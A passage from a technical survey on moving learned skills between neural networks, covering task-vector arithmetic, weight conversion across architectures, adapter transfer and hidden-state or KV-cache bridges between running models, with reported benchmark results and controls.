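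A hidden state can still give the receiving model information it could not produce by itself. In *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), researchers trained three copies of Show-o2, a model that handles both text and images, on 56 stories. While the original model answered questions about the stories, they replaced its hidden states for the subject of each story with those from a trained copy. With states from the three copies, the original's correct answers rose from 41 out of 56 to 47, 47 and 49. Its weights did not change, so the corrections came from the copies' states. But the experiment was small, and it needed no alignment map because the models shared a starting point. The original model also needed new states for each question and learned nothing it could use without them.

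None of the transfers between separately trained models clearly gave the receiver knowledge it lacked. *Plato's Key* retrieved facts from the receiver's own weights, though there is some doubt about the dark memories. The larger Gemma model could already write French before a smaller one steered it towards French. Murphy and Brostow's vectors raised the scores of words and classes that were already among the receivers' possible outputs. Converted probes are a partial exception, because they can save an engineer from labelling examples for a new model, but they give information to the engineer and leave the model unchanged.

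## Moving a learned skill by editing weights

A weight edit lasts, so it could let the student keep a skill, whereas a converted hidden state affects a model only while someone keeps supplying it. Several teams have used the weight change from fine-tuning one model, or the effect of that change, to make a matching edit to another model's weights. Most of their controlled experiments use image classifiers.

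### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022. Suppose a pre-trained model has the weights (2, 1, 4), and fine-tuning it on traffic signs gives (3, 1, 4). The task vector is the difference, (1, 0, 0). Fine-tuning the original model on satellite photographs instead gives (2, 1, 6), with a task vector of (0, 0, 2). Adding both vectors to the original weights gives (3, 1, 6), a model that should handle both tasks. Subtracting the first vector from the original weights gives (1, 1, 4), a model that should be worse at traffic signs but about as good at other tasks.

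Real task vectors overlap and can interfere with each other, so engineers usually scale them down. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) scaled task vectors to a quarter of their strength and added them in pairs to the models they came from. Average accuracy on the two tasks rose from 58.3% to 78.8%.

Model merging is the wider practice of combining several fine-tuned models into one without further training. Some methods, such as DARE, try to reduce interference. DARE drops most entries of a task vector at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Most methods require all the fine-tuned models to come from the same pre-trained model.

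### Why the models must share a starting point

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a task vector from one model can change the wrong weights in another. Suppose model A's first neuron detects stripes and its second detects spots, and its output for "zebra" gives them weights of 1 and 2. Fine-tuning raises the weight for stripes by 2, so the task vector is (2, 0). Model B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with weights (2, 1). Adding (2, 0) to B's weights gives (4, 1), which raises the weight for spots instead of stripes. The correct edit would have been (0, 2).

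Re-basin methods search for the ordering of one model's neurons that best matches the other's, then reorder the task vector the same way. They generally need two models of the same design and width, and the neurons of separately trained models may not correspond one to one.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, tested this on two image transformers with the same design (ViT-B/16) but different training images. The unedited target model averaged 62.2% accuracy on eight datasets. Adding the other model's task vectors directly lowered this to 54.2%, but adding them after reordering the neurons gave 63.7%. Fine-tuning the target itself gave 92.9%.

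### Converting a task vector

Son and colleagues' own method, BiCo, replaces the reordering with rotations. When a layer receives the input $x_t$ at training step $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta_t\, g_t^\top x_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The task vector for that layer is the sum of these changes:

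$$\tau_A = -\sum_t \eta_t\, g_t^\top x_t.$$

Its columns therefore use the coordinates of the layer's inputs, and its rows use those of the layer's outputs. BiCo runs the same calibration examples through both pre-trained models and fits two orthogonal Procrustes maps, $R_{\text{in}}$ on the inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ on the gradients. The converted task vector is

$$\hat\tau_B = R_{\text{out}}^\top\, \tau_A\, R_{\text{in}}.$$

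For example, if B lists both its inputs and its outputs in the opposite order from A, a change in the top left corner of A's table corresponds to one in the bottom right corner of B's.

With 100 calibration images for each task, the average accuracies were:

| Target for task vectors from a ViT-B/16 | No edit | BiCo | Direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, different training images | 62.2% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
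| Wider model | 57.7% | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| Wider and deeper model (ViT-L/14) | 73.0% | 83.2% | 94.7% |

The paper reports a gain of 12.9 points for the last row instead of 10.2, but its average for the unedited model does not match the scores it lists for the eight datasets. Both maps are necessary, since converting only the inputs gave 61.2% in the first setting, slightly worse than no edit. With 10 calibration images instead of 100, the wider model's gain fell from 18.9 points to 4.1. The calibration images also need labels, because the gradients come from the task's loss.

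In *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) present ARIADNE, a method that works from hidden states instead of converting the task vector. It measures how fine-tuning changed the source's hidden states on some calibration examples and rotates that change into the target's coordinates. If $D$ is the rotated change and $H$ holds the inputs to one component of the target, ridge regression finds a small weight edit $\Delta W$ that makes $H\,\Delta W$ close to $D$. The method repeats this for each layer and needs no labels. Using ten calibration batches, it raised a ViT-L/14 from 73.9% to 84.5% with skills from a ViT-B/16, in about 53 seconds per task. BiCo reached 77.1% and took 33 minutes. From the larger model to the smaller, ARIADNE raised accuracy from 67.0% to 79.0%, and BiCo raised it to 68.1%. Son and colleagues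 got a much larger gain from BiCo for a similar pair of models, so the size of ARIADNE's lead probably depends on the settings.

### Platonic Task Arithmetic

Park and Cho's method, published in October 2026, works between models with even less in common. It applies to vision-language models, which turn images and text into embeddings (fixed-length lists of numbers). To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a stop sign" and picks the closest. This lets it attempt a task before being fine-tuned on it.

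The researchers suggest that fine-tuning different models on one task has a common effect, which they call the platonic task vector after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. To measure it, they choose a set of probe images $x_i$ and write a prompt $p_j$ for each class. If $f$ gives the embedding of an image and $g$ that of a prompt, the Universal Task Descriptor is the table with entries

$$U_{ij} = f_{\text{ft}}(x_i)\cdot g(p_j) \;-\; f_{\text{pre}}(x_i)\cdot g(p_j).$$

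For example, if fine-tuning raises the match between a satellite photograph and "forest" from 0.20 to 0.29, the table entry for that pair is 0.09. With 300 images and 10 prompts, every model's table is 300 by 10, so researchers can compare or add descriptors from models of different sizes.

Across six model families, descriptors of the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.473, compared with 0.227 for descriptors of different tasks in the same model. On average, the descriptor therefore depends more on the task than on the model. The two ranges overlap, however, since the descriptors of two tasks involving aerial photographs had a similarity of 0.573.

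To transfer a skill, the method looks for a table $A$ that changes each of the target's image embeddings from $f$ to $(I + \alpha A)f$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Let $F$ hold the target's embeddings of the probe images and $G$ its embeddings of the prompts. At full strength, and before the model rescales the embeddings to length 1, the edit changes the matches by $FA^\top G^\top$. The method makes this as close as possible to $U$ by least squares, with penalties $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ that limit the size of the edit:

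$$A^\top = (F^\top F + \mu_a I)^{-1} F^\top U\, G\,(G^\top G + \mu_b I)^{-1}.$$

Suppose two probe images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two prompts have those same embeddings in the same order, and the descriptor has a single non-zero entry, 0.2, for the first image and the second prompt. If we ignore the penalties, the edit moves the first image's embedding to (1, 0.2) and leaves the second image's unchanged. It also moves the embedding of an image that was not a probe from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.76).

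In four of the six families, the last layer produces the embedding by multiplying an internal state by a matrix $W_p$. Replacing $W_p$ with $(I + \alpha A)W_p$ therefore builds the edit into that layer without changing the model's size or speed. The other two families need a slightly different edit to their last layers.

Park and Cho fine-tuned all six models on eight tasks and gave each target two tasks from two other models, in 3,360 combinations. Accuracy averaged 61.0% before the edit and rose by 18.1 points on one task and 11.6 on the other. These gains were 80% and 74% of those from descriptors measured on the target itself. Accuracy on two unrelated tests, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, fell by 1.8 and 3.2 points. Random tables of the same size ruined the models, so the gains must come from the content of the descriptors.

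The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table shows gains in percentage points:

| Task | Other models' descriptors | Target's own descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 33.6 | 38.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 30.2 | 35.8 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28.5 | 33.8 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 9.0 | 13.9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 6.4 | 10.2 |
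| Car models (Cars) | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| Everyday scenes (SUN397) | −1.2 | 2.0 |

Subtracting a descriptor removes a skill. On average, subtracting a descriptor from another model lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the chosen task, 4.5 on CIFAR-100 and 6.7 on ImageNet. At half strength, the drops were 23.0, 1.0 and 1.7 points. Subtracting a descriptor from the target model itself was more selective than subtracting an ordinary task vector. The descriptor lowered accuracy by 36.3 points on the chosen task and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.1 and 13.4 for the task vector.

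The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter on the target to reproduce the same descriptors. This takes about ten minutes for each pair of tasks, while the least-squares edits take seconds, but it is usually more accurate and does less damage to ImageNet. They compared both versions with ordinary distillation from the same fine-tuned models on the same images:

| | EuroSAT | DTD | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
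| No edit | 50.3% | 56.3% | 73.3% |
| Least-squares edit | 85.5% | 64.9% | 72.6% |
| Adapter trained on descriptors | 92.5% | 64.4% | 72.8% |
| Distillation | 96.4% | 77.6% | 68.0% |

Distillation taught the two tasks better than descriptors but harmed an unrelated ability more. Descriptors record only how fine-tuning changed the source, whereas distillation also makes the target behave more like the source in general.

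Each descriptor also contains more than the common effect. Suppose it is the sum of a shared part and a model-specific remainder $\eta$ times as large, and the remainders are unrelated to each other and to the shared part. Two descriptors would then have a cosine similarity of $1/(1+\eta^2)$. A similarity of 0.473 gives an $\eta$ of about 1.06, so the remainder would be about as large as the shared part. That a single platonic task vector exists is still a hypothesis.

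The method is also limited to models that compare images or sounds with text, so it does not apply to an ordinary language model. It worked on audio models, but in a smaller test. Ilharco and colleagues had also proposed a third operation, analogy, which tries to build a skill from related ones. For example, to recognise animals in sketches, it takes the skill for animals in photos, subtracts the one for vehicles in photos and adds the one for vehicles in sketches. Analogies worked little better than transferring just one of the related skills, even within a single model.

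### LoRA adapters for language models

When a developer replaces a language model, adapters made for the old version may stop working. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that old adapters for Llama 3.1 8B worked well on some updated versions of the model but not on others, depending on what the update had changed.

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that tag films as a particular phone user would. After an update to Qwen3-4B that kept its architecture, copying the old adapter lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 51.6%. For the change from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, they tried LoRASuite, a published method for converting adapter weights. Accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. They had to write their own version of LoRASuite because the released code did not support these models, so the 8.9% may understate what the method can do.

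Distillation worked much better. The Heirloom system runs up to 128 stored film descriptions through the old personalised model and trains a new adapter to match its probabilities for 15 tags, without needing the user's original tags. The Phi model scored 56.7%, compared with 57.0% before the upgrade. With a teacher that had not learned the user's preferences, it scored only 43.0%. When the new model wrote its own film descriptions, the score was 54.9%, so the stored descriptions are not essential.

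Weight conversion has had some success between closely related models. In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved adapters from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version that also handles images. They used ridge regression to fit a map $T$ from the new model's hidden states to the old one's and replaced the adapter's table $A$ with $AT^\top$. They still trained the converted adapter on labelled examples of the new task. Average accuracy on ten text tasks was 83.3%, compared with 82.2% when training started from a random adapter. In the one task order where they tested the map separately, it added 0.66 points.

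*Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports moving adapters between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with no data or training. Park and Cho counter that the method relies on matching the main directions in the two models' weights and does not generalise across model families. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) converts adapters between related image generators, such as Stable Diffusion XL and a smaller model distilled from it. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) avoids conversion by training a special adapter on attention patterns, which are similar across language models, instead of on hidden states. This approach does not work for the many existing adapters that lack this design. As of December 2026, distillation is still the better-supported way to move an adapter's skill to a substantially different language model.

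### Whether the target learns anything new

Park and Cho's least-squares edit can only rearrange information that the target already extracts. The new embedding is a function of the old one, so two images with the same embedding before the edit still have the same embedding afterwards. The edit transfers a better way of using existing features, which can still be valuable, as the large gain on satellite images shows.

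BiCo and ARIADNE change layers throughout the network, so in principle they could create new features, but the experiments do not show that they do. Both were tested on target models that could already do the tasks fairly well, and both had trouble with SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene. Direct fine-tuning raised a ViT-L/14 from 73.8% to 82.4% on SUN397, while BiCo reached 74.7%. ARIADNE gained only 0.2 points on the same dataset. This may be because tasks with many similar classes depend on fine distinctions, which models seem to share less than broad categories.

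Ordinary adapters also seem to build largely on what a model has already learned. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained adapters for 17 tasks at different stages of a language model's pre-training. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, the adapters improved accuracy on three tasks on which the model already scored 55% to 58%. On the other 14, accuracy stayed at the level of always guessing the most common answer. If an adapter trained directly on a weak model cannot give it a skill, a converted adapter is unlikely to either.

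An experiment at NVIDIA did give a network knowledge it lacked. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had 13 AI agents look for ways to use 141 trained models (the donors) to set the weights of an untrained language model (the target). The target's 119.6 million weights were laid out differently from those of every donor, and the agents could not use training data or gradient updates. After nearly 12 days, they had lowered the target's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte of text, 62% of the way to a trained GPT-2 of similar size. The best method wrote the donors' statistics about which token tends to follow which into the target's input and output layers, then added some information about nearby context. This knowledge is real but much simpler than what a trained language model knows.

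None of these experiments tested whether a weight edit could teach a separately trained model a specific fact or a procedure such as long addition.

### How far the edits are data-free

| Method | Data used during the transfer | Senses of "data-free" it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors within one model | None | All four |
| BiCo | Labelled calibration examples | No teacher outputs |
| ARIADNE | Unlabelled calibration examples | No teacher outputs |
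| Platonic Task Arithmetic | Unlabelled task images and class names | None, as tested |
| Heirloom, stored inputs | Inputs that trained the old adapter | None |
| Heirloom, self-generated inputs | Text written by the new model | No original data, no real data |
| *Cross-LoRA* | None | All four, if it works as reported |

Making a task vector or adapter still takes training data. BiCo and ARIADNE could also avoid the teacher's original data if their calibration examples came from elsewhere. Park and Cho describe their method as label-free but not data-free. Their probe images came from the same training sets as the fine-tuned sources, although other images of the same classes might work. The descriptor consists of changes in the teacher's outputs (its match scores), so the method is still close to distillation.

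The NVIDIA agents built their weights without a training corpus, but they used the donors' predictions and needed text to measure which of their many attempts worked best.

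## Passing hidden states between running models

Engineers can also connect two running models so that one uses the other's internal states as it answers. They train a small module, called a bridge, that feeds the sender's states into the receiver, and they keep the weights of both models fixed. They usually train the bridge to improve the receiver's answers, so it can supply information that the receiver's own states lack, whereas the rotations that Cheng and colleagues used for concept vectors only matched one model's coordinates to another's.

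Receivers often score much higher with a bridge than alone. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the sender, because training a bridge can improve the receiver even without input from another model.

### What the KV cache holds

When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes three lists of numbers from the token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query $q_t$ with the keys $k_s$ of all the tokens so far, then takes a weighted average of their values $v_s$:

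$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of each key. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again.

During prefill, a language model reads the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. During decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, which is much slower. It can access the prompt only through the cache at this stage, so an engineer can change the answer by changing the cache, without changing the prompt.

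The cache for a piece of text can contain information that isn't in the text. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, placed worked examples before a question, ran the prefill and deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly, versus 58.4% with no examples and 63.4% with the whole cache. The question's keys and values therefore preserved about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from the examples.

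### Converting the sender's cache

In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same prompt. If $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$ and $C^S_{m(n)}$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, the bridge $F_n$ computes a correction and adds it:

$$C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\; C^S_{m(n)}\big).$$

A trained switch at each layer turns the correction on or off, because enriching the cache helped in some layers and hurt in others. The researchers trained the bridge on 500,000 samples from a general fine-tuning dataset, with the usual next-token prediction loss on the answer. They report 6.4–14.2% higher average accuracy than the individual models, and 3.1–5.4% higher than an exchange in which the sender first wrote an analysis of the question.

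In that design, the receiver still has to read the prompt. Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues removed this step in *Swarm Telepathy* (October 2026). Their sender reads a document, the bridge converts the sender's cache to the receiver's format, and the receiver answers questions from the result. The bridge is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It starts from the receiver's stored embeddings for the document's tokens, so it still needs the text, but looking up embeddings takes almost no computation.

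The researchers first trained the bridge to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed itself. They then trained it on the receiver's answers. Training took 44 million tokens of English text and less than a day on one graphics processor for each pair of models.

The second stage matters because converted hidden states can closely match their targets and still be useless to the receiving model. Zhang and Xin (2026) used a trained linear map to send hidden states from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The converted states had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.97 with their targets, but they did not help the receiver.

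Alabdulkareem's team tested ten pairs from 12 models in six families, on 17 benchmarks. On average, the receivers scored between 92% and 143% as high as when they read the text themselves. Some of the figures above 100% probably reflect how the answers were worded. With a Granite model as sender, SmolLM3's score on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts, rose from 11.5 to 43.3. The score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that replies in full sentences scores low even when it is right. The bridge was trained on MuSiQue's training questions, and it may simply have made the receiver's answers shorter.

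Comparing different senders for the same receiver gives better evidence. Here are the scores of Llama 3 8B alone and with converted caches from three other models:

| Test | Llama alone | Gemma 3 4B as sender | Qwen 3 4B as sender | Qwen 3 32B as sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 80.6% | 70.2% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.2% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 60.0% | 43.0% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
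| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.2% | 69.0% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 28.4% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 19.2% |

On the three multiple-choice tests, the score depended heavily on the sender. The receiver and the training data were the same each time, so the sender must have contributed something. On the two mathematics tests, where the receiver had to write out a solution, Llama scored lower than it did alone, even with the largest sender.

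One possible reason is that the sender processes the question and the options before the bridge converts its cache. By then its hidden states may already indicate the right option, so the receiver would only have to output it. When the task requires a long solution, the receiver has to generate most of the steps itself.

The bridge also transferred abilities that its training text did not cover. On a Chinese knowledge test, Qwen 3 4B scored 69.7% and Llama 3 8B scored 51.2%. With Qwen's converted cache, Llama scored 65.1%, although the bridge was trained only on English. In another test, a Gemma model captioned pictures, and the bridge converted Gemma's cache entries for the captions. With those entries, the text-only Llama answered 39.6% of questions about the pictures correctly, compared with 13.3% when it received the captions as text.

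Llama also beat Gemma, which scored 34.2% when given the picture. Gemma's cache can hardly explain that, so part of the gain probably came from the way the bridge had trained Llama to answer. Converting a cache that Gemma computed from the same caption without the picture would show how much of the gain came from visual information.

### Adding the sender's hidden states

The second design adds the sender's converted hidden states to the receiver's own while the receiver processes the prompt, instead of changing the receiver's cache directly. The receiver then computes its keys and values from the combined states. This needs only one map per layer, whereas converting a cache usually needs separate maps for keys and values. It also suits newer models in which some layers keep a running summary of the text instead of a full cache.

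The startup Mostik has built a closed system that links GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, to Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Mostik's own report that the system closed 47% of the gap between the two models' scores in mathematics and coding. If the small model scored 60% and the large one 80%, for example, the combined system would score 69.4%. Mostik has not disclosed its training data.

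Shen's team built an open alternative, PLatour, which they published in November 2026. At each receiver layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, it computes

$$\tilde h^R_{\ell,t} = h^R_{\ell,t} + a_t\, W_\ell\, h^S_{m(\ell),t}.$$

Here $h^R$ and $h^S$ are the hidden states of the receiver and the sender, and $m(\ell)$ is the sender layer at about the same relative depth. The factor $a_t$ is 1 for every prompt token before the last and 0 from the last prompt token onward, so the sender stops contributing before the receiver starts generating text. The bridge is the table $W_\ell$, whose entries all start at zero, so the receiver initially behaves exactly as it would alone.

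The researchers did not train the bridge to make the two models' states agree. Two trainable maps could agree perfectly by turning every state into zeros, much as M2KT's geometric loss can reach zero without any learning. Instead, they rewarded correct answers. The receiver writes eight answers to each question, and answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

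$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight answers are right, each has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong answer has −0.54. Training adjusts the bridge to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. The researchers also trained a second version, PLatour-SFT, on written examples instead of rewards.

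PLatour, with a sender of 35 billion parameters, raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 59.1% to 74.6% on 135 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Mostik reports 70.7% with its much larger sender. PLatour also scored higher on three coding tests, though by only 0.15 points on one. The comparison is not well controlled, because PLatour used separate bridges for mathematics and coding, while Mostik may have used one for both.

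### How a bridge can teach without the sender

Freezing both models does not prevent learning, because the bridge has weights of its own and its output feeds into the receiver. Suppose the sender's hidden state is $(1, s)$, where the first number is the same for every prompt and $s$ depends on the question. Compare two possible bridges:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2s \end{pmatrix}.$$

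The first adds the same vector to the receiver's hidden state for every question. This is steering, and it could help by making the receiver check its work or answer in the required format. The second adds something that depends on how the sender processed the question. Both can earn rewards, and the training does not favour the second over the first.

A bridge can also adapt to each question without a second model. If the receiver acts as its own sender and the layers match exactly, the equation becomes

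$$\tilde h^R_{\ell,t} = (I + a_t W_\ell)\, h^R_{\ell,t}.$$

The bridge then works much like a LoRA adapter, except that it acts on hidden states instead of weights. With either one, the receiver improves because of the training questions and rewards.

### The four controls of PACT-Check

Shen and colleagues therefore propose PACT-Check, which compares a bridged system with four controls:

- **Dummy signal.** Fixed averages, calculated beforehand from 500 training prompts, replace the sender's hidden states. They enter only at the standard wording around each question, and the sender does not run at all.
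- **Unrelated signal.** The sender reads a different question of the same length, while the receiver reads the correct one.
- **The receiver talking to itself.** The researchers train a new bridge with the receiver in both roles.
- **Receiver-only training.** They fine-tune the receiver with no sender, either through a LoRA adapter or by changing all its weights.

The first two controls use the already trained bridge, while the other two need new training runs. The PACT-Score, or margin, is the system's accuracy minus that of the best control. The table compares this margin with the system's gain over the untrained receiver, Qwen3-1.7B. All figures are in percentage points. Each system used whichever of two Qwen3 senders gave it the higher accuracy.

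| Test | Cache-to-Cache: gain | Margin | PLatour-SFT: gain | Margin | PLatour: gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, answer only | +18.5 | +11.7 | +21.3 | +14.5 | – | – |
| MMLU-Redux, answer only | +29.7 | +22.1 | +28.9 | +21.4 | – | – |
| Chemistry, answer only | +21.9 | −16.7 | +39.5 | −1.0 | – | – |
| Chemistry, with reasoning | −0.4 | −24.9 | +16.4 | −8.2 | +27.9 | +3.3 |
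| GSM8K, with reasoning | −5.0 | −12.7 | +4.8 | −2.9 | +8.5 | +0.2 |
| MATH500, with reasoning | −5.5 | −14.4 | −1.3 | −10.2 | +4.8 | −4.1 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that a sender can help. Both tests have more than a thousand questions, and the margins are far too large to be chance. On MMLU-Redux, Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's score from 54.0% to 83.7%, close to the 84.9% that the largest sender scored alone. However, a bridge that carried only the letter of the sender's answer could produce the same result, so the gain does not show that the receiver acquired the concepts behind the answer.

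The chemistry results show that a gain can be misleading. Cache-to-Cache improved the receiver's short answers by 21.9 points, but the best control improved them by 38.6. PLatour-SFT outperformed the 235-billion-parameter sender on this test but did not beat its controls. When the receiver also had to write out its reasoning, PLatour kept a margin of 3.3 points, which is weak evidence because it amounts to about seven of the 210 test questions.

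PLatour's gains in mathematics were almost entirely reproducible without a larger model. On GSM8K its margin was only 0.2 points, well within chance, and on MATH500 the best control was 4.1 points ahead. The larger experiment with Qwen3.5-4B gave a similar result. The researchers tested it on the 80 AIME problems that did not overlap with their training or validation data:

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy |
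|---|---|
| Untrained receiver | 59.2% |
| PLatour with a 35-billion-parameter sender | 75.6% |
| Trained list of numbers in place of a sender | 72.7% |
| Receiver as its own sender | 72.4% |
| Receiver-only training, LoRA | 72.7% |
| Receiver-only training, all weights | 77.0% |

The test had only 80 problems, so differences of a few points are unreliable. But replacing the sender with a trained list of numbers that contained no information about the question still gave about four-fifths of PLatour's gain. Using a larger sender, with 397 billion parameters, did not help either. PLatour then scored 71.9%, apparently because its training became unstable.

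Mostik's 47% measures the performance of the combined system, and only controls of this kind could show how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

The sender may have contributed something even when the margin is negative, because receiver-only training may make better use of the same questions than a bridge, which learns partly from them and partly from the sender. A drop in accuracy from the unrelated signal is also hard to interpret, since information about the wrong question could mislead a receiver even if it gained nothing from information about the right one. Every pair in the gain-and-margin table belongs to the Qwen3 family, and Shen's team did not test Swarm Telepathy.

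### What a claim of concept transfer requires

A higher score is therefore not enough to show that concepts passed from one network to another. The bridged system also has to outperform a receiver trained on the same material without the sender. Sorte's pilot of M2KT had no such control.

Shen and colleagues recommend choosing tasks on which the sender knows considerably more than the receiver, and the receiver can use the extra knowledge but still has room to improve. They warn that test questions must not appear in the training data. Mathematics tests are a poor choice if the receiver can learn the necessary skills by practice.

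It would be better to use invented facts that only the sender has learned, the control suggested earlier for dark memories, as long as the bridge trains on other subjects. To distinguish concepts from finished answers, the sender should read only a name, such as that of an imaginary country. The receiver should then answer a question that the sender never saw and that requires combining several facts about what was named.

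### Cost and speed compared with text

Bridges save time mainly because the sender doesn't have to write anything:

| System and models | Measure | Text | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | Total time per question | 1,596 ms | 445 ms |
| Swarm Telepathy, Qwen 3 4B to Llama 3 8B | Sender's computing time per message | 8,752 ms | 2,150 ms |
| Swarm Telepathy, Gemma 3 12B to Qwen 3 4B | Sender's computing time per message | 19,761 ms | 2,888 ms |

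In the first comparison, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, and the receiver took 308 milliseconds when it worked alone. The bridge is faster than sending text but slower than having the receiver work alone.

Alabdulkareem and colleagues also compared the accuracy of text and the bridge. In the text version, the sender summarised a document before anyone asked a question, and the receiver answered from the summary. In the bridge version, the researchers compressed the converted cache to about as many token entries as the summary had. Across seven datasets and five summary lengths, switching from text to the bridge raised average scores for the three pairs of models from 42.9 to 57.8, from 42.9 to 61.9 and from 38.0 to 56.2. The paper's claim of 40% higher accuracy comes from these scores and is a relative figure, while the absolute gains are 15 to 19 points.

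A summary is a weak baseline, however, because it leaves out details that a later question may need. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long medical records, Llama 3 8B scored 45.0% with the longest summary and 55.0% with a compressed cache of similar length. It scored 57.0% with the whole converted cache and 66.8% when it read the records itself. Reading the records was the most accurate method, but it is slower. At 64,000 tokens, Llama needs about 8 seconds to read a text, while the bridge needs about 1.3 seconds to convert a cache that the sender has already computed.

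A compressed cache also takes up far more data than a text summary of the same length. Llama 3 8B stores 65,536 numbers for each token, or about 131 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A compressed cache of 254 entries, the average for that pair, therefore takes up about 33 megabytes, while a 254-token summary takes up about one kilobyte. The difference matters little within one machine, but sending the cache over a slow connection could cancel the savings. People also can't read the cache the way they could read the summary.

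Each pair of models needs its own bridge in each direction, so 12 models would need 132. The researchers suggest converting every model's cache to and from a common format, which would need only 24 bridges, but they have not built this version. Simple maps take less compute but work poorly between model families. For Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, a linear map calculated directly from calibration data averaged 30.5 across the 17 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the trained bridge.

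PLatour runs both models on the prompt, but only the smaller one, the receiver, writes the answer, so for long answers the total time is close to what the receiver would take alone. In the Russian news report *Российские математики научили нейросети общаться без слов*, Darth Sahara (2026) writes that Mostik's system costs a twentieth as much to run as GLM-5.2. The models exchange internal states, although the report describes them as exchanging weights.

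### Help with one answer, or lasting learning

The sender's contribution exists only in the receiver's hidden states and cache for a particular text, so it is lost once the system deletes the cache. An engineer could save the cache and reuse it for more questions about the same document, but the receiver's weights would remain unchanged.

The bridge remains after the sender is gone, and the dummy-signal control shows that it can hold useful learning of its own. That learning came from the training questions and rewards, and it accounts for most or all of the gain in PLatour's mathematics results. The clearest contributions from a sender, on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Redux, last only as long as each question's cache.

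These systems need training data, so they are not data-free in the stricter senses. Cache-to-Cache used 500,000 training samples, and Swarm Telepathy used 44 million tokens. PLatour used about 1,900 to 19,000 questions for each bridge, all with answers that a program could check. Reward training avoids using the sender's written answers, which PLatour-SFT used for its reasoning tasks. After training, every transfer still requires the sender to read a prompt or document.

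An engineer could make the sender's help permanent by recording the receiver's answers while the bridge is connected, then fine-tuning the receiver on those answers with the bridge removed. The receiver would then hold the knowledge in its weights, but would have learned it from examples, as in ordinary distillation.

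## How models teach one another today, and what faster transfer would change

Companies already use one model to improve another on a large scale, mostly by training the student on text generated by the teacher. The evidence comes from company reports, government documents and news investigations, few of which include controlled comparisons. It suggests that once one model has a skill, others can acquire it with few resources. Whether faster transfer would speed up AI progress as a whole depends on how much of each development cycle goes into transfer, and no one appears to have published a direct measurement of that.

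### Current practice

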